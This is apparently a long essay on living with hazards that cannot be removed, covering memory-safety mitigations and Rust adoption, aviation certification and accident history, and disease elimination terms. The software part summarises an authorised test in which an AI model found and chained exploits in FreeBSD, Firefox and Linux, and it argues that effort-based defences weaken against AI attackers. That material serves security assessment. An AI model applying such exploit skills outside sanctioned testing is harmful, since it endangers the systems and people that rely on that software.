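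Memory errors in C are much harder to fix than SQL injection, which can happen only where a program sends a command to a database. Database developers could offer a safer version of that one operation, and other programmers could switch to it query by query. In C, almost any line that handles a list or an address can damage memory, so there is no single operation to replace.

Engineers have therefore concentrated on making memory errors less useful to an attacker. These are the main defences:

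| Defence | How it works | What it blocks | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | The program puts a secret value next to the return address and checks it before returning | Overruns that cross the secret value to reach the return address | Overruns elsewhere in memory, and writes that skip over the secret value |
| Non-executable memory | The processor refuses to run code from memory that the program can write to | Code that an attacker smuggles in as data | Reuse of the program's own code in a different order |
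| Address randomisation | The operating system loads code and data at unpredictable places | Attacks that need to know an address in advance | Attacks that first get the program to reveal an address |
| Control-flow integrity | The program checks certain jumps against a list of permitted destinations | Jumps to arbitrary places | Jumps to a permitted but wrong destination, and attacks that change only data, such as a user's privileges |
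| Memory tagging | The processor compares a tag on the address with a tag on the memory | Most accesses to the wrong memory | Accesses where the two tags happen to match, or where the attacker has learned the tag |

All five are mitigations, and each has to be present exactly where the mistake is. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes a case from the operating system FreeBSD. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, were testing how well its model Claude Mythos Preview finds and exploits flaws. The model found a stack overrun that had been in FreeBSD for 17 years. FreeBSD's developers had chosen a setting that adds canaries only to certain functions, and the faulty function was not one of them. From the source code, the team might have expected a canary to stop an attack, and they noticed it was missing only because the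 model's attack worked.

Memory tagging is the most recent of the five. Arm's version uses four-bit tags, which allow 16 different values. Suppose a program frees some memory, reuses it under a new random tag, and then mistakenly accesses it through the old address. The old tag matches the new one 1 time in 16, and the processor catches the error the other 15 times. If an attack needs two such accesses with independent tags, both go undetected 1 time in 256.

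Those odds are good for a single attempt, but they get worse if the attacker can try again. If the program restarts with fresh tags after each crash, an attacker who makes 16 attempts has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − (15/16)¹⁶) of getting through at least once, though the crashes might alert someone. The software that hands out memory can also give neighbouring blocks different tags, so the processor always catches an overrun into the next block. David C cites memory tagging as a measure that solves the confusion of data and instructions at its root. This seems too generous, because tagging catches many errors only with some probability and leaves the programmer's mistake in place.

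### Seventy per cent, year after year

Microsoft has the longest record of what such defences achieve. Matt Miller's 2019 slides for the company, *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape*, describe how attacks changed over two decades from easily exploited stack overruns to complex, expensive chains of several exploits. They also show that memory-safety errors stayed at about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities Microsoft patched each year from 2006 to 2019, although it kept introducing new mitigations.

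The mitigations were meant to make mistakes harder to exploit, not to reduce their number, and the results on exploitation were much better. Microsoft reported that most of its vulnerabilities were not known to have been exploited, that broad exploitation had become uncommon, and that many attackers had switched to tricking people out of their passwords. The constant 70 per cent shows only that memory errors remained the same share of the flaws people found, while the total number of flaws rose.

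Microsoft still decided that this was not enough. In *A proactive approach to more secure code*, its security manager Gavin Thomas lists what the company's developers already had: tools that analyse code for errors, tools that run programs on large numbers of test inputs, coding guidelines, reviews, training and compilers with built-in mitigations. He concluded that the industry should stop adding more of these measures and instead give developers languages in which they can't introduce the flaws.

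Miller's slides include a memory error in the core of Windows that Miller himself introduced in 2016. If a specialist in preventing these errors makes them, better training is unlikely to eliminate them.

Miller also looked for complete solutions within C++, one kind of memory error at a time. He judged each candidate by whether it covers every case, whether a company can enforce it, whether anyone can verify that it is in place, and how much trouble it causes developers. Some kinds of error have a fairly simple solution. For example, a program that reads memory before storing anything there may pick up leftover data, which software can prevent by clearing all memory before handing it out. He found use-after-free much harder to eliminate as a category. For errors in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once, he lists the solution as "Unknown".

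### What a memory-safe language guarantees

A memory-safe language takes responsibility for memory away from the programmer. When a program tries to access the tenth item in a list of five, the language's checks stop it before it reaches memory outside the list. To prevent use-after-free, many languages rely on a garbage collector, as JScript did. Rust, a newer language designed for the same jobs as C++, relies mostly on checks made before the program runs. Each piece of memory has one owner, and the compiler tracks which code may use it and for how long. The compiler rejects any program that could use the memory after its owner is gone.

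A Rust program that tries to go past the end of a list normally stops with an error. An attacker may still be able to crash the program this way, but can't corrupt its memory and take control.

In its comparison, Microsoft rated Rust a complete solution for every kind of memory error on Miller's list. It rated C#, a garbage-collected language, a complete solution for all except simultaneous use of the same memory. But Miller considered C# unsuitable for much of the software that runs closest to the hardware, where C and C++ are most entrenched.

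The guarantee has several gaps. Software that controls hardware or calls a library written in C has to handle raw memory addresses. In Rust, programmers do this inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where the compiler allows operations that it cannot check. A language's implementation can also have bugs, as JScript's garbage collector did. And the guarantee doesn't cover a team's existing C code, even if the team writes new features in a memory-safe language.

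Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps different customers' programs apart on a shared cloud computer. The developers had written the monitor in a memory-safe language, but the error was in one of the unsafe operations. A customer could use it to write outside the permitted memory and crash the host, though the model did not manage to build a working exploit that took over the host.

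Under the four tests, the class of failure is memory corruption in code that the compiler checks. This failure is impossible if the compiler, the runtime and any unsafe code beneath it are correct. The protection lasts without maintenance, since a programmer who makes the mistake next year will get the same error message. It also holds against an adversary, though an adversary will look for flaws in the unsafe blocks.

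### Android's figures

Google's Android team has adopted Rust on a large scale. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, from above 70 per cent in 2019. The 2025 figure covers Google's own changes and outside open-source code in five languages. Vander Stoep published it in November but expected little change by the end of the year because Android works to a 90-day patch window.

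The Android team achieved this mainly by writing new code in safe languages, without rewriting all the old code. Help Net Security points out that converting a large body of C and C++ can take years and a great deal of money, which is the usual objection to switching. Android's approach avoids most of that time and expense, but it leaves the remaining C and C++ in use for a long time. The share could in principle fall because other kinds of flaw had become more common, so the number of flaws per line of code is a better measure of Rust's effect.

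Vander Stoep estimates that density at 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The Rust figure is based on the one such vulnerability the team had found in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust.

If flaws occur independently and at a steady average rate, a count of one is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true average of about 0.03 to 5.6. Dividing by 5 million lines gives a range of about 0.005 to 1.1 per million. Even at the top of that range, Rust would have about 900 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than C and C++. The exact ratio is therefore very uncertain, but if chance is the only source of error considered, it is fairly safe to say that the ratio is in the hundreds or more.

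This calculation does not account for other weaknesses in the comparison. Researchers have had far longer to find flaws in the old C and C++ code than in the new Rust code, and the two bodies of code may do different jobs. If nine more flaws remained undiscovered for every one found in the Rust code, its density would be 2 per million lines, which is still 500 times lower than in the C and C++ code. Only an enormous bias could close the gap, but a much smaller one could make "a thousand times" wrong.

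CrabbyAVIF, an image library written in Rust, could write past the end of its memory because of an error in unsafe code. It was a near miss, since Android's engineers caught the flaw before any public release. They assigned it the number CVE-2025-48530 so that the repair would get priority. A mitigation in Scudo, the Android component that allocates memory, helped them find it. Scudo surrounds some large blocks of memory with guard pages, which the program may not touch. The overrun hit a guard page and crashed the program, which made the flaw visible and, according to Vander Stoep, impossible to exploit on devices that use Scudo. Not every Android manufacturer uses Scudo, and Google is working to make it mandatory. The crash reports did not clearly show that an overrun was the cause, which slowed the engineers down until they corrected the reports.

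About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C and C++, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities, but the team has found one. Vander Stoep says nobody knows for sure why unsafe Rust has so few. He suggests that an unsafe block leaves most of the compiler's checks on, that programmers keep such blocks small and separate, and that reviewers look at them more carefully.

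Switching to Rust seems to have saved work as well. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review, and developers rolled back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Many of the same engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but tasks were not assigned at random, so teams may have chosen Rust for work that suited it.

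### Friction and hard barriers

Mitigations have always worked partly by wasting an attacker's time. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues distinguished defences that create friction, by making an attack tedious, from hard barriers, which make a step impossible. They argued that defences that depend on friction "may become considerably weaker" against AI models. A person may give up after a week of tedious work, but a model does not get bored and can run in many copies at once.

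Their results show how quickly attacks can become easier. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. On the same test, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that confines a hijacked program, so these were not complete attacks on the browser. In several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos Preview found many memory errors that an outsider could trigger over a network, but Linux's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them. When it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

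This is good evidence that such models can produce exploits cheaply, but weaker evidence for the distinction between friction and hard barriers, because the team did not test them separately. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and outsiders could check only a small part of the work because vendors had patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws at the time.

Carlini and colleagues' examples of hard barriers are also puzzling. They name address randomisation and non-executable memory, yet they report that the model got past address randomisation in Linux, usually by using a second flaw to find out where things were in memory. In one case it needed no memory error to do this, because the system disclosed an address by design.

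Address randomisation is hard to defeat by guessing, but it depends on a secret that a single leak can reveal. Finding a leak takes long, tedious work, which models can keep doing, so by the team's own argument randomisation seems closer to friction than they allow. Non-executable memory is a better example of a hard barrier, because the processor will not run code from a protected page, however much effort an attacker makes, as long as the protection stays on. But it blocks only one technique, and attackers can still reach their goal by reusing existing code.

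David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president for AI security, reached a similar conclusion on economic grounds in an August 2026 speech at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, CIO Dive reports. He said that attackers exploit only about 90 vulnerabilities a year out of tens of thousands documented, and that the industry has come to rely on that scarcity. Miller's reassuring picture of 2019 also relied on it. Weston believes that AI is now undermining that scarcity. Microsoft's own scanning system found more than 200 vulnerabilities in the company's version of Linux and automatically produced 182 demonstrations that they were real. A separate benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities yielded about 157 working exploits, or 17 per cent.

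The gap between those two success rates is a reason for caution. A demonstration may only crash a program, although Weston said that many of Microsoft's were full exploits. None of these numbers includes attacks by criminals, but they show that a flaw that was safe to leave unfixed because nobody would bother to exploit it may not stay safe.

Weston's answer was to build software so that the flaws cannot arise, using memory-safe languages and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. He repeated the estimate that about 70 per cent of vulnerabilities are memory-safety errors and said they have been hard to eliminate partly because of the expense. AI may lower that expense too. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's Tractor programme aims to convert old C code into Rust automatically, and Carlini and colleagues list moving off legacy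 systems among the jobs models can already speed up. They expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the end, after a difficult transition.

Even converting all the code to Rust would leave other classes of flaws. Claude Mythos Preview also found ways to log in to web applications without a password and to become an administrator without permission. In these cases, the program handles its memory correctly and runs as written, but the code gives access to the wrong person. A compiler cannot reject such flaws because it has no information about who was supposed to have access.

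## Why does aviation accept hazards that it cannot remove?

Aircraft designers can't remove most of the hazards of flight. An airliner has to carry tonnes of fuel, its skin stretches each time the crew pressurises the cabin, and it has to descend near hills. Regulators therefore decide how rare an accident must be. After a crash, they often find that the estimated risk was too low, and in some cases they have then ordered manufacturers to remove the source of the problem.

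### One in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new airliner designs in the United States. Its main rule on equipment failures is section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations. The current wording, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

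Milder failures may happen more often. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the rule, gives approximate limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Required rarity | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
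| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

An extremely improbable failure is one that nobody expects to happen in the combined working lives of all aircraft of one type. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of a type and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would have about a 6 per cent chance of happening at least once in that time.

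The one-in-a-billion figure dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde should have fewer than one severe accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved laborious, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total, one in a billion per flight hour.

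The figure of 100 failures was an assumption. A design with 300 such failures, each exactly at the limit, would pass every individual check, but its total would be three times the original. The FAA has kept the limit because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable, and it warns that the limit is not an accident rate the agency aims for or expects.

Manufacturers use analysis to show that they meet the target, since no test programme could fly enough hours to confirm such a rate. Suppose an aircraft needs hydraulic pressure to stay in the air and has two pumps that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well inside the limit.

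Suppose the second pump is a standby whose failure nobody would notice, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. On average, the last test was 500 hours ago, so the chance that the standby has already failed is about 1 in 200. The main pump then fails after the standby has failed about once in 20 million hours, which is 50 times too often. Testing the standby every 10 hours reduces this to about once in 2 billion hours. Hidden failures have contributed to accidents, and in 2024 the FAA began to require manufacturers to eliminate the significant ones as far as practical or shorten the time they can stay hidden.

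The calculation is also wrong if one cause can stop both pumps, such as dirt in a shared fluid tank. The FAA therefore treats any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Designers have to assume that single failures will happen, however unlikely they seem. A calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

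The ban on single failures is the more dependable half of the rule because a manufacturer can satisfy it without knowing how often a pump breaks. The manufacturer still has to recognise which failures would be catastrophic.

### Cracks that engineers assume are there

Section 25.1309 doesn't cover the strength of the airframe, where metal fatigue is one of the main hazards. Metal that is stretched repeatedly can crack under loads far too small to break it when applied once. An airliner's cabin stretches on every flight as it fills with compressed air during the climb, then shrinks back as it releases that air during the descent.

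The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in service, made the problem notorious. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing 56 people. British investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the cabin burst, after about 3,000 real and simulated flights in total. De Havilland's own test section had lasted several times as long. But the company had first overloaded that section to prove its strength, which made the metal around the weak points more resistant to fatigue than the same metal in the aircraft it sold.

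Designers responded by adding spare structure, so that if one part broke, its neighbours could carry the load. In 1977 the tailplane of a Boeing 707 freighter broke off near Lusaka, Zambia, and all six people on board died. The tailplane had spare structure, but it didn't hold long enough for anyone to find the crack.

The next year the FAA adopted damage tolerance. Under this approach, engineers assume that the structure already contains cracks, work out how fast they would grow, and schedule inspections to find them before they become dangerous. Laboratory tests give a growth law for each alloy:

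growth per flight = C(ΔK)ᵐ

Here ΔK measures how hard each flight pulls at the tip of the crack. It increases with the stress in the metal and with the square root of the crack's length. C and m are constants of the alloy, and for aluminium m is often between 3 and 4. If m is 4 and the stress stays the same, the growth per flight is ka², where a is the crack's length and k combines the constants. A crack ten times as long then grows a hundred times as fast. The number of flights it takes to grow from a detectable length a₁ to a critical length a₂ is

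N = (1/k) × (1/a₁ − 1/a₂)

In an invented example, a fuselage panel has a constant k of 0.00001 per millimetre per flight, inspectors can find a 5 mm crack, and the panel fails when the crack reaches 50 mm. The crack takes 100,000 × (0.2 − 0.02) = 18,000 flights to grow from 5 mm to 50 mm. Engineers divide this by a safety factor, say three, and order an inspection every 6,000 flights, which gives inspectors about three chances to find the crack. If each inspection has an 80 per cent chance of finding it, and the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 per cent.

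The interval depends heavily on the smallest crack inspectors can detect. If they inspect by eye and notice only cracks of 20 mm or more, N falls to 3,000 flights and the interval to 1,000. If they use an electrical probe that detects 2 mm cracks, the interval rises to 16,000 flights.

Damage tolerance is a mitigation, since the cracks are still there and the protection ends if the inspections stop. But unlike the Comet designers' approach, it doesn't require anyone to predict when a crack will start.

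### When the inspections can stop

When a part cracks sooner than its designers expected, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to everyone who operates that model. The order may require repeated inspections or a "terminating action", a change that makes those inspections unnecessary. A draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* describes terminating action as removing the source of the problem, for instance by replacing a part or changing the design. This is usually as close as aviation comes to eliminating the hazard from that part.

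Under the draft, the agency makes the change compulsory where it can't rely on inspections. Inspections may be unreliable because the crack is hard to see or reach, the area is so large that inspectors will miss things, or the damage grows too quickly. The change is optional where inspections are good enough for the long term.

A directive for the Airbus EC135 helicopter shows how this works. The FAA published it in February 2026, directly after an emergency order for another model, *2026–01–51 Airbus Helicopters* (2026). Since 2014, the FAA had required owners to inspect a ring-shaped frame whose failure could cause the helicopter to lose its tail rotor. After a report of a crack that ran along six rivets instead of three, the FAA shortened the interval between inspections, to no more than 25 flight hours for certain helicopters. It also allowed owners to reinforce the frame as a terminating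 action, meaning one that ends the need for repeated inspections.

An inspection costs about $85, according to the FAA, while the reinforcement costs $2,883 or $5,133, depending on the kit. An owner who has to inspect every 25 flight hours would recover the cost of the cheaper kit after about 850 hours and of the more expensive one after about 1,500. Many owners therefore have a financial reason to choose the permanent repair.

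But the agency also admitted that it didn't know how fast the cracks grow, and that the frame could fail before anyone found a crack. By the draft manual's criteria, this is a strong argument for making the reinforcement compulsory. The FAA was considering doing that in a separate rule, because the inspections were too urgent to wait for public comment.

Even a terminating action needs some upkeep. The FAA held in a legal interpretation that operators have to maintain a modification that a directive has imposed. In *New AD Legal Interpretation Draws Ire from Maintenance Industry*, the Aeronautical Repair Station Association, which represents repair companies, had objected to the proposed version, arguing that the ordinary maintenance rules take over once the work is done. The two sides disagree about which rule applies, but under either one the protection ends if someone reinstalls the old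 kind of part.

An accident on 28 April 1988 exposed a gap in damage tolerance. An Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 5.5 metres of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. It had made almost 90,000 flights, most of them short hops between islands.

Boeing's designers had expected a single crack to grow until a flap of skin opened and let the air out in a controlled way. On this aircraft, many small cracks had formed at neighbouring rivets and then joined up. In the calculation above, the panel would then fail when a row of short cracks connects, rather than when one crack reaches 50 mm, and each crack may be too short to find until shortly before then. The 18,000 flights could shrink to a small fraction, and the chances of detection would no longer be independent, because whatever hid one crack probably hid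 the others.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage. It also listed the lack of a complete terminating action for the joint as a contributing factor. Boeing had not developed one, and the FAA had not required it.

The draft manual now lists widespread fatigue damage, the kind found on the Aloha aircraft, as a case where inspections are ineffective. Since 2010 the FAA has also required manufacturers of large airliners to set a limit on total flights or flight hours. An aircraft may not fly past that limit unless the manufacturer produces evidence for a longer one. Retiring an old aircraft removes the hazard, but only for that aircraft. Cracks are still common enough that the FAA issues new orders, such as the January 2026 order for the Boeing 757, *Airworthiness Directives; The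 Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026).

### Sparks and vapour in fuel tanks

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in the nearly empty centre tank had ignited. Air-conditioning units beneath the tank had warmed it, which helped the vapour form. The investigators never established for certain what ignited the vapour, but they thought the most likely cause was a short circuit outside the tank that sent too much voltage through the fuel gauge wiring.

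An explosion needs fuel vapour, oxygen and an ignition source. If engineers could be certain of removing any one of these, an explosion would be impossible. For decades the industry relied on keeping ignition sources out of the tanks. The FAA's first major rule after the accident, issued in 2001, continued that approach by ordering manufacturers to search their designs for any fault that could produce a spark or a hot surface.

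The search found faults that engineers had not foreseen, and the FAA concluded that nobody was likely to find them all. In March 2001 a Thai Airways 737 had exploded on the ground in Bangkok, killing a flight attendant. So in 2008 the agency also limited how often the vapour in fuel tanks could be flammable. In new designs, a centre tank of this kind may generally hold a flammable mixture for no more than 3 per cent of the fleet's operating time on average. Airlines had to modify many of the aircraft they already owned.

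Most manufacturers meet the limit by filling the space above the fuel with nitrogen. Compressed air from the engines passes through bundles of very thin tubes whose walls let oxygen escape more easily than nitrogen, and the remaining gas flows into the tank. At low altitude, fuel vapour can't explode once oxygen falls below about 12 per cent, compared with 21 per cent in ordinary air.

Suppose a faulty part makes a spark in a certain tank once in 100 million flight hours, and the tank is flammable 30 per cent of the time. If the two are unrelated, an explosion will occur about once in 330 million hours. If the second measure, nitrogen, cuts the flammable time to 3 per cent, an explosion will occur about once in 3.3 billion hours. If sparks are really ten times as common as the engineers estimated, explosions will be ten times as common with or without nitrogen, but the tank with nitrogen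 will still be ten times safer.

An ignition source and flammable vapour are sometimes related. A fuel pump is most likely to overheat when it runs dry, and a nearly empty tank also tends to warm up and fill with flammable vapour. In that case the benefit could be smaller.

In 2001 an industry advisory group reported that the cost of a nitrogen system outweighed its benefit. FAA engineers then developed a lighter and simpler system, which could be simple partly because it was a second layer of protection and didn't have to work on every flight. Airlines may fly for a limited time with it out of order. The system therefore doesn't eliminate the hazard, but it is a sensible response to the discovery that engineers had overestimated their ability to find every source of sparks.

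### How much can a warning achieve?

Pilots have often flown working aircraft into the ground because they didn't know where they were or how low they had descended. Engineers call this controlled flight into terrain. Aviation cannot remove the terrain, so its main defence is to warn the pilots.

The first ground-proximity warning systems used a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground directly below. A computer compared the height with how fast it was shrinking and warned the crew to pull up if the ground was approaching too fast. The FAA made these systems compulsory on large airliners after TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge near Washington in December 1974, killing 92 people.

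The altimeter measured height straight down, so it gave little notice of a steep slope ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines 757 crashed into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The warning had sounded about 12 seconds earlier. The crew tried to climb but left the speedbrakes extended, which reduced the climb.

Newer terrain-warning systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map and project its path forward, so they can alert the crew about a minute before a collision. An aircraft moving at 130 metres a second covers about 1.6 km in 12 seconds and almost 8 km in a minute, so a minute's warning leaves much more room to climb. The FAA made these systems compulsory on most turbine-powered airliners between 2002 and 2005.

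The record improved dramatically. In the early 1970s, US airlines lost large passenger jets this way near Juneau, in the Florida Everglades and near Washington, among other places, within about three years. No large US passenger jet has had a fatal accident of this kind since Cali. The equipment was not the only reason, because air traffic controllers also gained automatic low-altitude alerts, and airlines improved their training and approach procedures. But such a long gap, despite heavy traffic, is hard to explain without the equipment.

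Aircraft with terrain warning systems have still flown into high ground. In July 2010 an Airblue Airbus hit hills near Islamabad, killing 152 people, although the system had been warning the crew for more than a minute. In May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit a mountain with 45 people on board. The captain had switched the warnings off because he thought the map was faulty. Investigators found that the crew could have avoided the mountain by reacting up to 24 seconds after the first alert.

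In August 2013 a UPS cargo aircraft struck the ground short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, and both pilots died. UPS had not installed a later version of the warning software, which would have alerted the crew several seconds earlier. The NTSB could not say whether the earlier alert would have saved them.

Terrain warning is a mitigation by the four tests, though an extremely good one. It addresses accidents in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground. These accidents are much rarer but still possible, because the pilots have to believe the warning and act on it. The map and software also need regular updates, and a warning can't stop a pilot who intends to crash.

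The problem could reasonably count as solved if the standard is tolerable risk, but the risk stays this low only while airlines keep their existing precautions. If an airline stopped teaching pilots to check their minimum safe altitude because the computer would warn them, the old accidents could return. A fix for the whole class of failure would let the airline drop at least some of those precautions.

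The US Air Force has gone a step further with the F-16 fighter. If the pilot doesn't react, a computer takes control and pulls the aircraft up. Recovery no longer depends on the pilot's response, but a faulty computer or sensor could now move the controls when it shouldn't.

### The 737 MAX and the pilot as a safeguard

Boeing's 737 MAX had that weakness. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when it calculated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one of the two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

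Section 25.1309 forbids a single failure from causing a catastrophe, but this design could still be certified because Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, the second-mildest of the four severity classes above. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The ban on single failures doesn't apply to a major failure, which is allowed to be 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one. The NTSB later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

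The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a crew error, so it still lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond correctly if they can recognise the problem and their workload isn't excessive. In its 2024 guidance, however, the FAA tells manufacturers to check such assumptions with pilots and human-factors specialists. The guidance also implements Congress's instruction, in a 2020 law, that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilot response times.

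In November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA told crews in an emergency directive to treat the problem like any other runaway of the tail's trim motor, by switching the motor off and adjusting the trim by hand. This is a procedure, which puts it near the bottom of the ranked lists. The faulty design stayed in service while Boeing worked on new software.

In December the agency estimated that without a design change there would be about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. If the fleet grew to 5,000 aircraft and each flew 90,000 hours, the total would be 450 million flight hours. Fifteen accidents would then be one per 30 million flight hours, more than 30 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure.

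The FAA's defenders could argue that only a few months of this risk mattered, because a repair was on the way. A fleet of 350 aircraft flying ten hours a day for four months would accumulate 420,000 hours. At one accident in 30 million hours, the chance of a crash in that time would be about 1.4 per cent. An official could perhaps have accepted that as an interim risk, though airlines could have grounded the aircraft instead.

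On 10 March 2019, a little over four months after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people. An estimate that was far too low is a much more likely explanation than very bad luck. The crew had switched off the trim motor, as the directive required. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

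Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, including the FAA on 13 March. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a set amount. It activates only once for each event, and it can't push the nose down further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. Airlines must also give pilots new training.

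This fixes the whole class of false readings from a single sensor, and it doesn't depend on pilots remembering a procedure under stress. But it assumes that the two sensors won't fail in the same way. In 2008, water froze inside two sensors on an Airbus A320 during a test flight near Perpignan, France. Both gave the same wrong reading, and the crew lost control. All seven people on board died. If this happened on a 737 MAX, the limit on how far MCAS can push the nose down would still protect the aircraft.

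### A locked door

After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required strong, locked cockpit doors. On the Airbus A320, cabin crew who got no answer from the pilots could enter an emergency code that unlocked the door after a short delay. A hijacker might force someone to reveal the code, so a pilot inside could refuse entry with a switch that blocked the keypad for five minutes.

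On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked him out, then set the autopilot to descend towards the French Alps. The captain pounded on the door, and in the last moments the terrain-warning system sounded. All 150 people on board died. In November 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner had already locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane in Namibia, killing 33 people.

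The door worked as intended by letting the person inside overrule the person outside. Its designers had assumed that the attacker would be outside. In ISO 12100's terms, the door was a protective measure that introduced a new hazard. A wider analysis might have revealed this hazard, but the one-in-a-billion calculations would not have, because the FAA excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the external events that manufacturers have to consider in them.

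The cockpit door has no easy fix. If the captain can always get in, so can a hijacker who takes the captain's code. French investigators recommended no change to the locking system and focused instead on pilots' mental health, medical confidentiality and support for pilots who fear losing their licence.

Days after the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would enter whenever a pilot left. The next year it let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. German airlines dropped the practice in 2017, partly because each swap kept the cockpit door open longer and gave an attacker in the cabin a better chance to get in.

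## What does medicine mean by controlled, eliminated, eradicated and "never"?

Epidemiologists use different terms for reducing a disease to zero cases and for being able to stop fighting it. The difference matters because a country may have no cases this year only because its nurses vaccinate every child. Hospitals have a similar problem with medical errors but use words more loosely. For example, the errors that the English health service calls "never events" happen about once a day.

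### Five degrees of success

The usual definitions come from the Dahlem Workshop, a meeting of disease specialists in March 1997. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, lists its five terms:

| Term | What the effort achieves | Where | Must the measures continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Fewer cases or deaths, down to a locally acceptable level | Locally | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
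| Elimination of disease | No cases of the disease | A defined area | Yes | Tetanus in newborns |
| Elimination of infections | No infections with the agent | A defined area | Yes, to stop the agent from spreading again | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No infections, permanently | Worldwide | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | Everywhere | Nothing is left to act against | None |

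Elimination therefore means something weaker for a disease than it does in engineering. A country that has eliminated measles has to keep vaccinating, whereas a workshop that has stopped using flammable solvent no longer needs a fan for the vapour.

Tetanus shows the difference between a disease and an infection. The bacteria live in soil and can enter a newborn through the cut umbilical cord. Health workers can bring cases to zero by vaccinating mothers and cutting cords with clean instruments. The bacteria stay in the soil, so babies would start dying again if health workers stopped.

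Health agencies sometimes call a disease eliminated while cases still occur. The World Health Organization (WHO) counts tetanus in newborns as eliminated once every district has fewer than one case per 1,000 live births. Its target for eliminating leprosy "as a public health problem" was fewer than one patient per 10,000 people, so a country of 50 million could meet it with almost 5,000 patients. Under the Dahlem definitions, both count as control.

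Eradication is attractive because a health service can eventually stop paying for it. Suppose a control programme costs $30 million a year indefinitely. If economists discount future costs at 3 per cent a year, the programme's total cost is $30 million ÷ 0.03 = $1 billion in today's money, and an eradication campaign costing $700 million would save money. At 6 per cent, the total is only $500 million and the same campaign would lose money, unless they also count the illness it prevents. Dowdle reports that the workshop could not settle whether or how to discount such distant benefits. He also warns that a campaign can take money and staff away from equally serious diseases, and that a failed one damages health workers' credibility.

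### Smallpox is gone, but the virus still exists

Smallpox was a good candidate for eradication by all three of the workshop's main criteria. Health workers had a vaccine that stopped transmission, they could recognise the disease by its rash, and the virus had no animal host. The last person to catch it naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977.

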